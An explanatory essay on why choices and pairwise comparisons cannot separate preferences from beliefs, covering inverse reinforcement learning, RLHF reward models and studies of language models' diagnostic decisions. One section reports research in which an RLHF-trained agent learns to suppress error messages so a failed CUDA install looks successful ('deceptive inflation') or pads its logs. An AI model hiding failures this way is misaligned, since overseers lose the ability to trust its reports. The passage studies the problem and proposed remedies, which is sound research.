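The first term makes frequent actions more rewarding than rare ones. The last term is the value the agent expects to have tomorrow, discounted to today. If the observer decides that an action leads to bad states, the formula raises the immediate reward for that action just enough to explain how often the agent takes it.

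Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and two actions in each, such as accepting and refusing, there are 2n unknown rewards. The policy gives one number per state, the log-odds of accepting, so n numbers remain free, one for the value of each state. One of these doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice.

Suppose the observer knows that the courier correctly believes the chance of injury is 10 percent, and sets the reward for refusing to zero. If he gives the well state a value of 13.1 and the injured state a value of 2.0, accepting earns 2 and an injured day earns −10.5. Starting tomorrow injured then costs her 10 in today's terms, which is 0.9 times the fall in value. If he gives the injured state a value of 7.6 instead, accepting earns 1.5, an injured day earns −4.9, and the injury costs her 5. In both cases she accepts 73 percent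 of the time:

2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 1.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1

The difference matters once her situation changes. If the council salts the road and she learns it is now safe, the first reward function predicts that she will accept 88 percent of the time, and the second 82 percent. Rawat and Rust describe a more dramatic case from robotics, in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged creature by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The creature failed completely under the method that had mixed up the reward with the way its body worked, but developed a new crawling gait under the method that had tried to separate them.

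### Watching the same reward twice

Cao and colleagues also show that observing two agents can identify the reward function when the transition model is known. In their Theorem 2, the agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If these differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the agents' choices.

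"Enough" here means that a change to the values in one setting never has the same effect on the rewards as a change to the values in the other, unless at least one of the changes adds the same amount to every state. Cao and colleagues call such settings value-distinguishing. The courier's settings meet this condition whenever her two discount factors differ. They would not meet it if she were as likely to get hurt when she refused as when she accepted, because then nothing could be learned about injury from her choices, however she discounted the future.

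Suppose a second courier has the same rewards and beliefs but a discount factor of 0.45. She cares less about being injured tomorrow, so she accepts more often. The reward function with an injured day at −10.5 predicts that she will accept 81.5 percent of the time, and the one with −4.9 predicts 77.6 percent, so the observer can tell from her choices which is right. Two very similar discount factors would also satisfy the theorem, but small errors in the estimated policies could then produce large errors in the inferred reward.

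An observer also has to know the two discount factors and be right in assuming that the rewards are the same. But people who discount the future differently may well also differ in how much they mind an injury.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Cao and colleagues suggest estimating the transition model from what happens after each action. For the courier, this would show how often deliveries on the icy road lead to injury. But she acts on how likely she believes an injury is, which may differ from the actual rate.

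Theorem 1 still applies if we replace T with any transition model the agent might believe, because its proof uses only the model she plans with. For every belief the observer might attribute to her and every choice of values, some reward function makes her policy optimal, so her choices don't rule out any belief.

When a courier is well, her log-odds of accepting are the reward for accepting minus the believed chance of injury times the harm, where the harm is the discounted fall in value if she starts tomorrow injured. Suppose accepting earns 2. One courier believes the chance of injury is 10 percent and the harm is 10, while another believes the chance is 20 percent and the harm is 5. Both have log-odds of 2 − 1 = 1, so both accept 73 percent of the time. An injured day earns −10.5 for the first courier and −4.9 for the second, but this affects rest and desk work equally, so they also behave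 alike when injured.

The table adds three more accounts of the same behaviour. The last two columns show how often she would accept after learning that the chance of injury is 10 percent, or that the road is safe.

| Believed chance of injury | Reward for accepting | Reward for an injured day | Harm of injury | Accepts if told 10 percent | Accepts if told road is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
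| 10 percent | 2 | −10.5 | 10 | 73% | 88% |
| 20 percent | 2 | −4.9 | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| 20 percent | 3 | −10.5 | 10 | 87% | 95% |
| 10 percent | 1.5 | −4.9 | 5 | 73% | 82% |
| Any | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

In the third row she fears the injury as much as in the first and thinks it twice as likely, but she also likes the work more. In the last row she doesn't mind being injured, so her belief about the risk has no effect on what she does. We get this row by setting every value in the formula to zero, which leaves only the logarithm of the policy, and then adding a constant. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimate because it only restates the observed behaviour as a reward. It still fits that behaviour perfectly, whatever belief about the risk we assume.

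Some predictions are the same in every row. If the app offers a bonus worth 1 for today's delivery only, the log-odds of accepting rise from 1 to 2 and she accepts 88 percent of the time, whatever she believes. Economists have identified other changes whose effects a forecaster can predict without knowing the reward exactly, but news about the road is not such a change.

The number of unknown beliefs grows quickly with the number of states, n. Each action in a state has n − 1 free probabilities, so two actions per state give 2n(n − 1) unknown beliefs. With ten states, the observer must infer 20 rewards and 180 beliefs from ten log-odds.

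A second discount factor doesn't solve this problem either. For each candidate belief, Theorem 2 allows at most one reward function up to a constant, but it doesn't determine which belief is right. Suppose the first row of the table is true, and the observer sees couriers with a discount factor of 0.9 accept 73 percent of the time and couriers with a discount factor of 0.45 accept 81.5 percent of the time. A believed injury chance of 20 percent also fits both figures if accepting earns 2.03 and an injured day earns −5.1. So the observer could still be wrong about the injury by a factor of two.

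A third discount factor could separate these two accounts in principle. At 0.2, one predicts that she accepts 85.4 percent of the time and the other 85.6 percent. An observer would need well over 100,000 choices to detect this difference reliably, and a slight error in the assumed noise could hide it. Watching her on a different road would also require the observer to find out what she believes about that road.

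Psychologists have built models that infer beliefs and desires together. Rawat and Rust describe work by Baker and colleagues in which an observer watches an agent who may hold false beliefs and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the agent thinks and wants. The observer always reaches an answer because she starts with a probability for each combination of belief and desire. But if two combinations predict the same actions, observing more actions won't change their relative probabilities. If she starts out thinking the first row of the table is three times as likely as the second, she will still think so at the end.

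### Restrictions on beliefs and rewards

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming, as the studies of insurance claims do, that people's beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Newer, model-free IRL methods do not estimate the transition probabilities and work directly from records of which state followed which action. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume rational expectations, since they treat the transitions that occurred as the ones the person expected.

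Suppose the true chance of injury is 10 percent, but the courier believes it is 20 percent and counts an injury as a harm of 5. An observer who knows that accepting earns her 2 and assumes she has rational expectations will infer from her choices that the harm is 10. A program that uses this estimate to choose deliveries for her will turn down one that earns 0.7, because it will calculate the expected harm as 1. The expected harm is actually 0.5, so she would have been better off accepting.

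Even under rational expectations, the observer needs to restrict the reward. In 2002, the economists Magnac and Thesmar did this by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this the anchor action. The choices leave n rewards free, and this restriction fixes that many. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same normalisation as an example of what point identification requires. Sometimes there is a natural anchor. In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it, now or later.

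If we set the courier's reward to zero both for refusing a delivery and for resting while injured, because she does no work in either case, we assume that a day in bed with a broken wrist is as pleasant as a day off. The estimated harm of an injury is then only 0.56, the value of the delivery she might have made. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions. These anchors also don't determine her beliefs about the risk. Her choices fit a believed 10 percent chance of injury if accepting earns 1.06, and a 20 percent chance if it earns 1.11.

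An observer who knows the reward can instead infer beliefs. If accepting earns 2 and the harm is 10, log-odds of 1 for accepting imply a believed 10 percent chance of harm. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this in a 2025 study of professional tennis, where the reward is reasonably clear because a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They used where players aimed their serves to infer how players thought each direction affected their chance of winning, and argued that distorted beliefs explained why some of the play was suboptimal. They also had to restrict the form of the beliefs, because even when the reward is known, there are far more probabilities than choices to infer them from.

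A deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that the way an agent's policy changes as a known final date approaches can identify her reward up to a constant. This requires that her rewards stay the same until that date, that the observer knows what each state is worth on that date, and that her actions can reach every state and affect the future in sufficiently varied ways. The proof assumes the transition model is known, but in the courier's case a deadline can also provide information about her beliefs.

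Suppose the courier's contract ends on Friday and nothing after that matters to her. On Friday she has no reason to fear an injury, so the log-odds of accepting equal the reward for accepting, which is 2. An injury on Thursday would spoil Friday, and one on Wednesday would spoil Thursday. Part of what she would lose is the chance to make the next day's delivery. The observer can calculate what that chance is worth on each day, so it is a loss of known size attached to the harm, like the charge for damaged equipment in the logit example. If she believes the chance of injury is 10 percent and an injured day earns −10.5, she accepts 88.1 percent of the time on Friday, 71.6 on Thursday and 73.2 on Wednesday. A courier who believes the chance is 20 percent can match the Friday and Thursday figures if an injured day earns −4.5, but she accepts 74.7 percent of the time on Wednesday.

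The observer would need thousands of such weeks to see the difference, and would have to be sure that her belief stayed the same all week. The assumption about Friday is harder to accept, because most people would still mind being hurt on the last day of a contract. If the observer doesn't know how much she would mind, the observer again can't separate that from her belief about the risk.

An, Hu and Xiao claim to identify both beliefs and preferences from choices over time. Their result must also depend on some restrictions, since without them any belief would fit the observed choices. Rawat and Rust's survey suggests that the question remains largely open, as they find relatively little work on how to tell whether people fail to choose the best action because their beliefs are false or because they cannot work out what it is.

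### Aims and mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the courier makes the best decisions her beliefs allow. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors, including false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and tries to split it into these two parts.

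Without assumptions about the planner, an observer cannot rule out any reward function for the person he is watching. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if it does so by ignoring the reward. Watching her in more environments need not help, because a planner can be irrational in a different way in each. A mistake about her reward function could also be serious. Whatever policy a program follows on her behalf, she might have a reward function for which the program falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

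Scientists who face too many explanations usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. They then consider three absurd accounts of a person's behaviour. For a courier who always accepts, these would be:

- She wants nothing and accepts out of pure habit.
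- She thinks only of the present moment and gets a reward for accepting, simply because accepting is what she does.
- She gets a penalty for accepting and always chooses the worst action available.

Each account needs little more than a description of what she does, so each is close to the shortest possible explanation. A believable account would have to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, which probably takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture, supported by evidence of how complicated and variable human judgements of rationality are. But they prove, for any reasonable programming language, that every believable account has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

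A preference for short explanations gives the observer at best a weak reason to reject an absurd account of the courier. Such an account can include the shortest program that generates her behaviour, even one that calculates the behaviour from her real aims, and then add a few lines that relabel the result as habit. The same argument might seem to undermine physics, since physicists also split what they observe into two parts, general laws and starting conditions. But physicists can refuse to replace a law with a list of everything that happened because the list is so much longer, whereas the absurd account adds only a few lines. If physicists' laws can also be relabelled this briefly, that is a reason to think physicists rely on more than simplicity too.

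Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions he cannot learn from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They think people must share some of them, since people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, and that a small number may be enough for the observer to infer the rest from data.

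The courier example partly supports this hope. If the observer assumes that she prefers more reward to less, plans correctly, and has one fixed belief about the risk, he can rule out the absurd accounts. If he also knows what a delivery is worth to her, the only unknowns are how likely she thinks the harm is and how bad it would be for her, and he knows the product of the two. These assumptions are modest for a courier, but they still don't tell him whether she overestimates the danger.

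### Wrong models of behaviour

Any IRL method has to assume some relationship between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model. Even when the model is right, several reward functions may fit the observed actions, as in Theorem 1. If the model is wrong, the true reward function may not be among those that fit. Skalse and Abate analyse both problems for the three most common models, one in which people always choose the best action and two in which they choose with different kinds of noise.

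Skalse and Abate argue that some error is unavoidable, because a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would have to solve many of the main problems of psychology. How much error a method can tolerate depends on its purpose. A program that only has to imitate the courier can use any reward function in the table, since they all produce the same actions, but a program meant to protect her interests needs the right one. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

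Some researchers have tried to build specific human traits into IRL. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but Evans and colleagues used a model in which people are especially impatient about the near future. Others have studied what happens if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities or about which options the person had. Being wrong about the options can ruin the inference. If the courier thinks that the app will drop her for refusing, her acceptance of a dangerous delivery is weak evidence of how much she minds an injury.

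A departure from rationality can help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people moving around a small grid with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. The rational planner always took a detour around the hole towards the larger reward, so its path was the same for several different reward functions. A short-sighted planner went for the smaller reward whenever there was one, so its path showed whether that reward was present. The second courier's low discount factor similarly provided information that the first courier's choices did not. But an observer who mistook the short-sighted planner for a rational one could conclude that it preferred the smaller reward.

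Most IRL methods also assume that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected total of their rewards. Skalse and Abate cite work by Singh and colleagues that extends IRL to people with other attitudes to risk. This extension makes the behavioural model more realistic but adds another unknown. As in the earlier examples, a courier who gives a known 10 percent chance a decision weight of 20 percent makes the same choices as one who believes the chance is 20 percent.

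## Reward learning from pairwise comparisons

A program can ask people which of two results they prefer instead of watching what they do. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their picks, and further training makes the chatbot favour responses that the reward model scores highly. If one response is useful but risky, picking the other is like refusing a bet. The annotator may refuse because they dread the harm or because they think it is likely.

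### Fitting the scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual reward model as a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the picks. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator picks A is

1 / (1 + exp[−(r_A − r_B) / σ])

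This is the logit model again, with B in place of refusing the offer. Developers usually set the noise scale σ to one. They then adjust the scores to minimise the sum, over all the judgments, of

log(1 + exp[score of rejected response − score of chosen response])

A judgment adds about 0.1 to this sum if the model scored the chosen response 2.2 higher than the other, and about 2.3 if the model scored it 2.2 lower. If 90 of 100 annotators pick A, the sum is smallest when A's score is about 2.2 higher than the other response's, because the formula then gives A a 90 percent chance of being picked.

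If all 100 pick A, the sum keeps falling as the gap widens, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. This matters because many developers replace the annotators' picks with a majority vote before they fit the model, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). A 55 percent majority and a 95 percent majority then look the same, so the developers lose their evidence about how large the preference was.

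### What the comparisons leave free

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any predicted pick, as Lambert notes. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a tax question, and nothing to the score of any poem, fits the data equally well. The scores therefore can't show whether a good tax answer is worth more than a good poem. This rarely matters for training, because the chatbot doesn't choose which prompt to answer.

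As in any logit model, the choices also don't determine the size of the rewards separately from the noise scale, which machine learning researchers call temperature. If 90 percent of annotators pick A, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature with the same rewards reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, so 75 percent pick A. Halving the reward gap at the original temperature has the same effect. Dividing one reward gap by another cancels the temperature, as before.

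### Reward size and the penalty for drifting

If developers trained a chatbot only to maximise its score, it would drift towards whatever responses the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective is the average reward minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

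old probability × exp(reward / κ)

Suppose the starting model gives only A or B, each half the time. With a reward gap of 2.2 and κ at 1, the trained model gives A 90 percent of the time. If the annotators had been twice as noisy, the learned gap would have been 1.1 and the model would give A only 75 percent of the time. Halving κ would return that share to 90 percent. Only the size of the rewards relative to κ affects the result, so developers who adjust κ until they like the chatbot's behaviour can compensate for an unknown temperature without measuring it.

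This works if the temperature is the same for every topic. If annotators are twice as erratic about medical advice as about poetry, then for the same true gap of 2.2, the chatbot gives the better poem 90 percent of the time and the better medical advice 75 percent of the time, and no single κ corrects both.

### A useful response that may cause harm

Suppose a user asks for code that lets customers log in to a website. Response A is short and fast but may have a security hole, while response B is longer and safe. Ignoring any harm, A is worth 3 more than B. The noise scale is 1, and annotators pick A 73 percent of the time.

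At 73 percent the log-odds are 1, so the annotators act as if A were better by 1. The expected harm must therefore be 2. It could be a 2 percent chance of a harm of 100 or a 20 percent chance of a harm of 10. The table compares these two accounts with a third, in which the annotators are right about the risk, assuming the true chance is 10 percent.

| Believed chance of harm | Size of harm | A's true advantage over B | Picks A if told the chance is 10 percent |
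|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 100 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 10 percent | 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 percent | 10 | 2 | 88% |

The reward model learns a gap of 1 in every case. With κ at 1, the trained chatbot gives A 73 percent of the time. If the developers trust the reward model and lower κ to 0.25, the chatbot gives A 98 percent of the time. This change is an improvement on the last account, but on the first it raises the average loss from 5.1 to 6.9, compared with always giving B.

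The calculation assumes that A's other advantages and the noise scale are known. If the noise scale were 2, a 73 percent share would mean that A seemed better by 2, and the expected harm would be only 1. Learning the noise scale would determine the expected harm, but not the chance of harm or its size separately.

### Annotators who see only part of the work

Annotators may misjudge the risk because they can't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who sees only a log of an AI agent's work. She forms a belief about what happened, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, using the reward she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good the work looks to her.

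In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA. It can skip the CUDA installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the annotator has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers that log to one with an error message, and the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In another example, the agent completes a step without logging it, and the annotator suspects that it skipped the step. The agent then learns to fill the log with detail she would rather not read, which they call overjustification.

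They prove that this kind of training can go wrong only in these two ways when any given state of the world always looks the same to the annotator. If an agent's behaviour is the best by RLHF's standard but not truly the best, it must show at least one of the two faults compared with any truly best behaviour that RLHF would not have selected.

The natural remedy is to take the annotator's beliefs into account. If she sees everything, her comparisons determine the total reward for each sequence of actions up to a constant. That is enough to find the best behaviour, though the reward for each step may remain ambiguous, as in inverse reinforcement learning. If she sees only part, her comparisons leave more undetermined, even when the system knows exactly what she believes. Theorem 5.2 shows that her choices cannot rule out changes to the rewards if they leave the total she expects the same for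 every log she might see. Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the annotator thinks both cases are equally likely and values the log at 4. Her valuation is consistent with success being worth 4 in both cases, or 10 with the messages suppressed and −2 without. An agent trained on the second set of rewards would learn to suppress its error messages, even though the system had modelled her beliefs correctly.

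For the login code, the harm can be calculated from the annotators' belief about the risk if A's other advantages are also known. If annotators put the chance of harm at 20 percent and A is otherwise worth 3 more than B, the harm is 10. But if A's advantage were unknown, the same choices would also fit an advantage of 2 and a harm of 5. To find A's advantage, annotators could compare B with a copy of A that they know to be safe. If the advantage is 3, they would pick the safe copy 95 percent of the time.

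Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. When the system took the human's beliefs into account, it found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The human was simulated, and the system was given her exact beliefs.

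Real beliefs are harder to obtain. Theorem 5.4 proves that when no ambiguity is left, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. For rare harms, though, an error of one percentage point isn't small. If annotators believe the chance of harm is 2 percent and the system assumes 3, it will infer a harm of 67 instead of 100. The theorem allows for this because its bound is looser when the annotator considers an outcome unlikely.

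### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Each piece of work has a true amount of every feature and an amount that the evaluator believes it has, which may be wrong. She rates the work by multiplying each believed amount by how much she likes that feature and adding up the results. The system is given the true and believed amounts and has to infer how much she likes each feature.

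In their example, which also involves insecure code, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which contains a vulnerability she doesn't notice. The features are vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Since she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how she feels about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits her ratings perfectly.

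Adding a fifth piece of code solves the problem if she notices its vulnerability and believes its only other feature is that it is valid. She believes the code with the unnoticed vulnerability is valid and has no other features, so the difference between the two ratings is her dislike of vulnerabilities. She still misreads the code with the unnoticed vulnerability, but the system can account for her mistake. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen can produce every combination that can really occur.

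All of this depends on knowing what she believes, and we can't learn that from her ratings. Lang and Forré point out that any ratings fit a trivial model in which the only feature is "goodness" and she perceives some amount of it in everything.

They hope to avoid needing an exact model by using a more flexible one that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true rewards and ratings that the true model allows. If the flexible model also has no ambiguity, it leads to the right rewards. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, though this is still a proposal. The approach would not help an observer who has no idea what annotators believe about the login code, because a model that covered both the 2 percent and the 20 percent account would contain two reward functions for the same feedback, so it would be ambiguous by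 definition.

### Annotators who disagree

RLHF usually pools judgments from many annotators and fits one set of scores. Lang and colleagues study annotators who lack information. They write that in 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied the reverse problem, in which the learning algorithm lacks information, such as who each annotator is.

Halpern and colleagues credit the three with bringing an old result about the Bradley–Terry model to RLHF. With unlimited data and no limits on how it scores each response, the model ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, so a strong objection from a minority can count for little.

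If every annotator thinks response A is better than response B by 1, they pick A 73 percent of the time. They also pick A 73 percent of the time overall if three quarters of them think A is better by 3.7 and the rest think it is worse by 20, even though A is then worse by 2.2 on average. Halpern and colleagues prove that this can happen with any formula for the noise except a straight line, so the overall percentages don't show which response is better on average.

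The two groups may have the same values. Suppose everyone thinks A is worth 4 more than B apart from the harm, and puts the harm at 100. Three quarters believe the chance of harm is 0.3 percent, which makes A better by 3.7. The others believe it is 24 percent, which makes A worse by 20. Perhaps the second group includes the people who know enough about security to have spotted the hole. In that case, averaging everyone's rewards would be the wrong response to the disagreement, and someone should check the code.

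Asking each annotator for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues report two studies proving that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the number of annotators of each type. Developers could then discover, for example, that a quarter of the annotators strongly object to code like A, but they still would not know whether those annotators value security more or had noticed something the others missed.

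### Weights that sum to one

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how a user weighs various qualities of a response from comparisons between responses that a program has already scored on each quality. They then use the weights to combine several language models, each trained to do well on one of those qualities. Choices reveal only the weights divided by the temperature, so the researchers require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one.

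This fixes the noise scale only as a normalisation, which is enough for combining models because only the relative weights matter. After 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personalised model beat an equal mixture in 91.7 percent of decided contests on radiology summaries, 77.1 percent on image captions and 64.3 percent on stories.

Requiring the weights to sum to one does not correct for misperceived risk. Suppose a user cares equally about usefulness and safety, but perceives each difference in safety as half as large as the program measures it to be. Her choices will imply weights of two thirds for usefulness and one third for safety, which sum to one, as do the correct weights of one half each. Shen and colleagues also rescale each comparison so that the largest difference in any quality counts as one. A slight difference in safety can then count as much as a large one.

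### Response times and stated strength

Another approach is to measure how quickly people choose, because they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, response times can reveal which option people prefer without any assumption about the shape of the noise.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed only against that annotator's other comparisons, because some people are slower than others. It then fits scores so that faster choices have larger gaps between the two options' scores. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. Shuffling the times removed the advantage.

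Kaufmann and colleagues note that even a complete ranking of preferences by strength identifies rewards only up to a linear transformation, so the unit of reward is arbitrary. Researchers can therefore use response times to tell that one difference in reward is larger than another, but they must still set the noise scale by convention.

They consider an AI that has to choose between a mediocre safe action and one that usually works well but is occasionally catastrophic, and they point out that it needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is. Response times could show this if annotators compared the outcomes, with the catastrophe plainly described. If annotators compare the actions instead, the strength of their preference also depends on how risky they think each action is. An annotator who sees a 2 percent chance of a harm of 100 in the login code is as torn as one who sees a 20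 percent chance of a harm of 10, and should take about as long to decide. An annotator may also be slow because she is looking for a security hole, which would make a strong preference look weak.

Developers can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this takes extra effort and that people may not be good at judging the strength of their preferences. Answers in a meaningful unit, such as dollars, determine the noise scale, much as a varying fee did for the risky job. But an annotator who values A at one dollar more than B has again stated only the net result, so her answer doesn't determine the belief.

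### Comparing known outcomes

Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap judgments based on partial views with expensive ones in which the annotator sees everything. This addresses the belief, because an annotator who knows that A has a hole and that hackers will use it no longer has to estimate the risk.

Comparisons are a poor way to measure a very large gap. Annotators who know about the hackers would pick B 99.9 percent of the time if the harm were 10 and practically every time if it were 100, so it would take thousands of judgments to tell the two apart. Telling annotators that A has a 2 percent chance of causing the harm works much better. They would then pick A 94 percent of the time if the harm were 10 and 73 percent of the time if it were 100, provided that they act on the chance they are given.

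## Language models' decisions with elicited probabilities

An annotator's choices don't show how likely she thinks a harm is. Manski's remedy is to ask people for their beliefs, but people who have just put a number on a risk may adjust their next decision to fit it, and paying them for accuracy can distort the number. Asking a language model avoids these difficulties. A researcher can ask it for a probability in one conversation and for a decision in a fresh one, where it has no record of its earlier answer, and can repeat both as often as needed.

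Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but to separate preferences from beliefs, it is enough to know whether a model's stated probability is the one that explains its decisions.

### Inferring costs from decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used language models' stated probabilities to infer how the models weigh diagnostic errors. Two of their four tasks used real patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two concerned fever and crying in young children, with cases drawn from probability models that clinicians had specified. The researchers tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

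In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If it said it could not make a decision, the researchers counted that as a deferral, so its options were to diagnose the condition, clear the patient or defer.

Let q be the stated probability, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed case and D the cost of deferring. The expected cost is (1 − q)F for diagnosing, qM for clearing and D for deferring. Yamin and colleagues assumed that the probability of each action is proportional to

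exp(−expected cost / σ)

This extends the logit model to three options. As before, choices identify M, F and D only relative to the noise scale σ, so the researchers set σ to one and interpret only the ratios M/F and D/F. They also assume that D, the penalty for deferring, is the same whether or not the patient is sick. Unlike setting σ to one, which only fixes the units, this assumption restricts the model.

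Suppose the loss is 10 for a false alarm (F), 40 for a missed case (M) and 4 for deferring (D). At a stated probability of 30 percent, the expected losses are 7 for diagnosing, 12 for clearing and 4 for deferring, so the model defers about 95 percent of the time. Below 10 percent it usually clears the patient, and above 60 percent it usually makes the diagnosis. From these two thresholds, an analyst can work out that the loss from a missed case is 4 times the loss from a false alarm, and the loss from deferring is 0.4 times the loss from a false alarm.

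The calculation depends on the model acting on the probability it states. If it acts on twice the stated odds, its real thresholds are about 18 and 75 percent. The same decisions then imply that the model weights a missed case only 1.4 times as heavily as a false alarm, and deferring 0.25 times as heavily.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities affected their estimates. When they added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5 percent. Averaging five answers to the same question changed these medians by less than 2 percent. The checks suggest that random errors have little effect, because they largely cancel out over many patients. But neither check would detect the error in the cost ratios of a model that always acted on twice the odds it stated.

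### Reported costs and revealed costs

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. All of the models reported a higher cost for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the relative cost of deferring.

To compare the two sets of costs, Yamin and colleagues used each set, with the stated probability, to calculate the best action for each patient, then counted how often the model had taken it. The table shows these counts as percentages. For the last two columns, they inferred new costs from decisions the models made after seeing extra information.

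| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | After seeing its own stated probability | After receiving instructions on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 73.7 |

The researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the same decisions, which gives them an advantage over the reported costs. But the researchers had only two ratios to adjust, so this advantage is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. On the diabetes cases, this model's decisions matched its inferred costs 98.6 percent of the time and never matched its reported costs.

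A high score can also be easy to achieve when a model defers on almost every patient, as happened in some settings. Assuming almost no penalty for deferring will explain these decisions very well, but we can learn little from them about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm. If the model never diagnoses or clears anyone, the ratio M/F is only partially identified.

### Changing the costs or the probability

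If a model's decisions combine a belief with a set of costs, a prompt that changes only one of these should have a predictable effect. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models which costs to use. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often not by the right amount. GPT-5 at high reasoning came within 20 percent of the required change more often than the other models, although its ratio moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings. At minimal reasoning, its ratio moved in the wrong direction in 25 percent of settings and often did not move far enough. Llama's ratios overshot most often, and DeepSeek's moved in the wrong direction most often.

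The researchers then predicted how much each instruction would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions. Predictions that assumed the model fully adopted the instructed costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used the costs they inferred from the model's decisions after the instruction. They conclude that most of the error in the first predictions arose because models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly. The second correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the inferred costs came from the same decisions whose effects the researchers were predicting.

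The researchers added the true probability to the models' prompts and predicted how much decisions would improve, assuming the models' costs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26). When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. They interpret this as evidence that seeing a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly.

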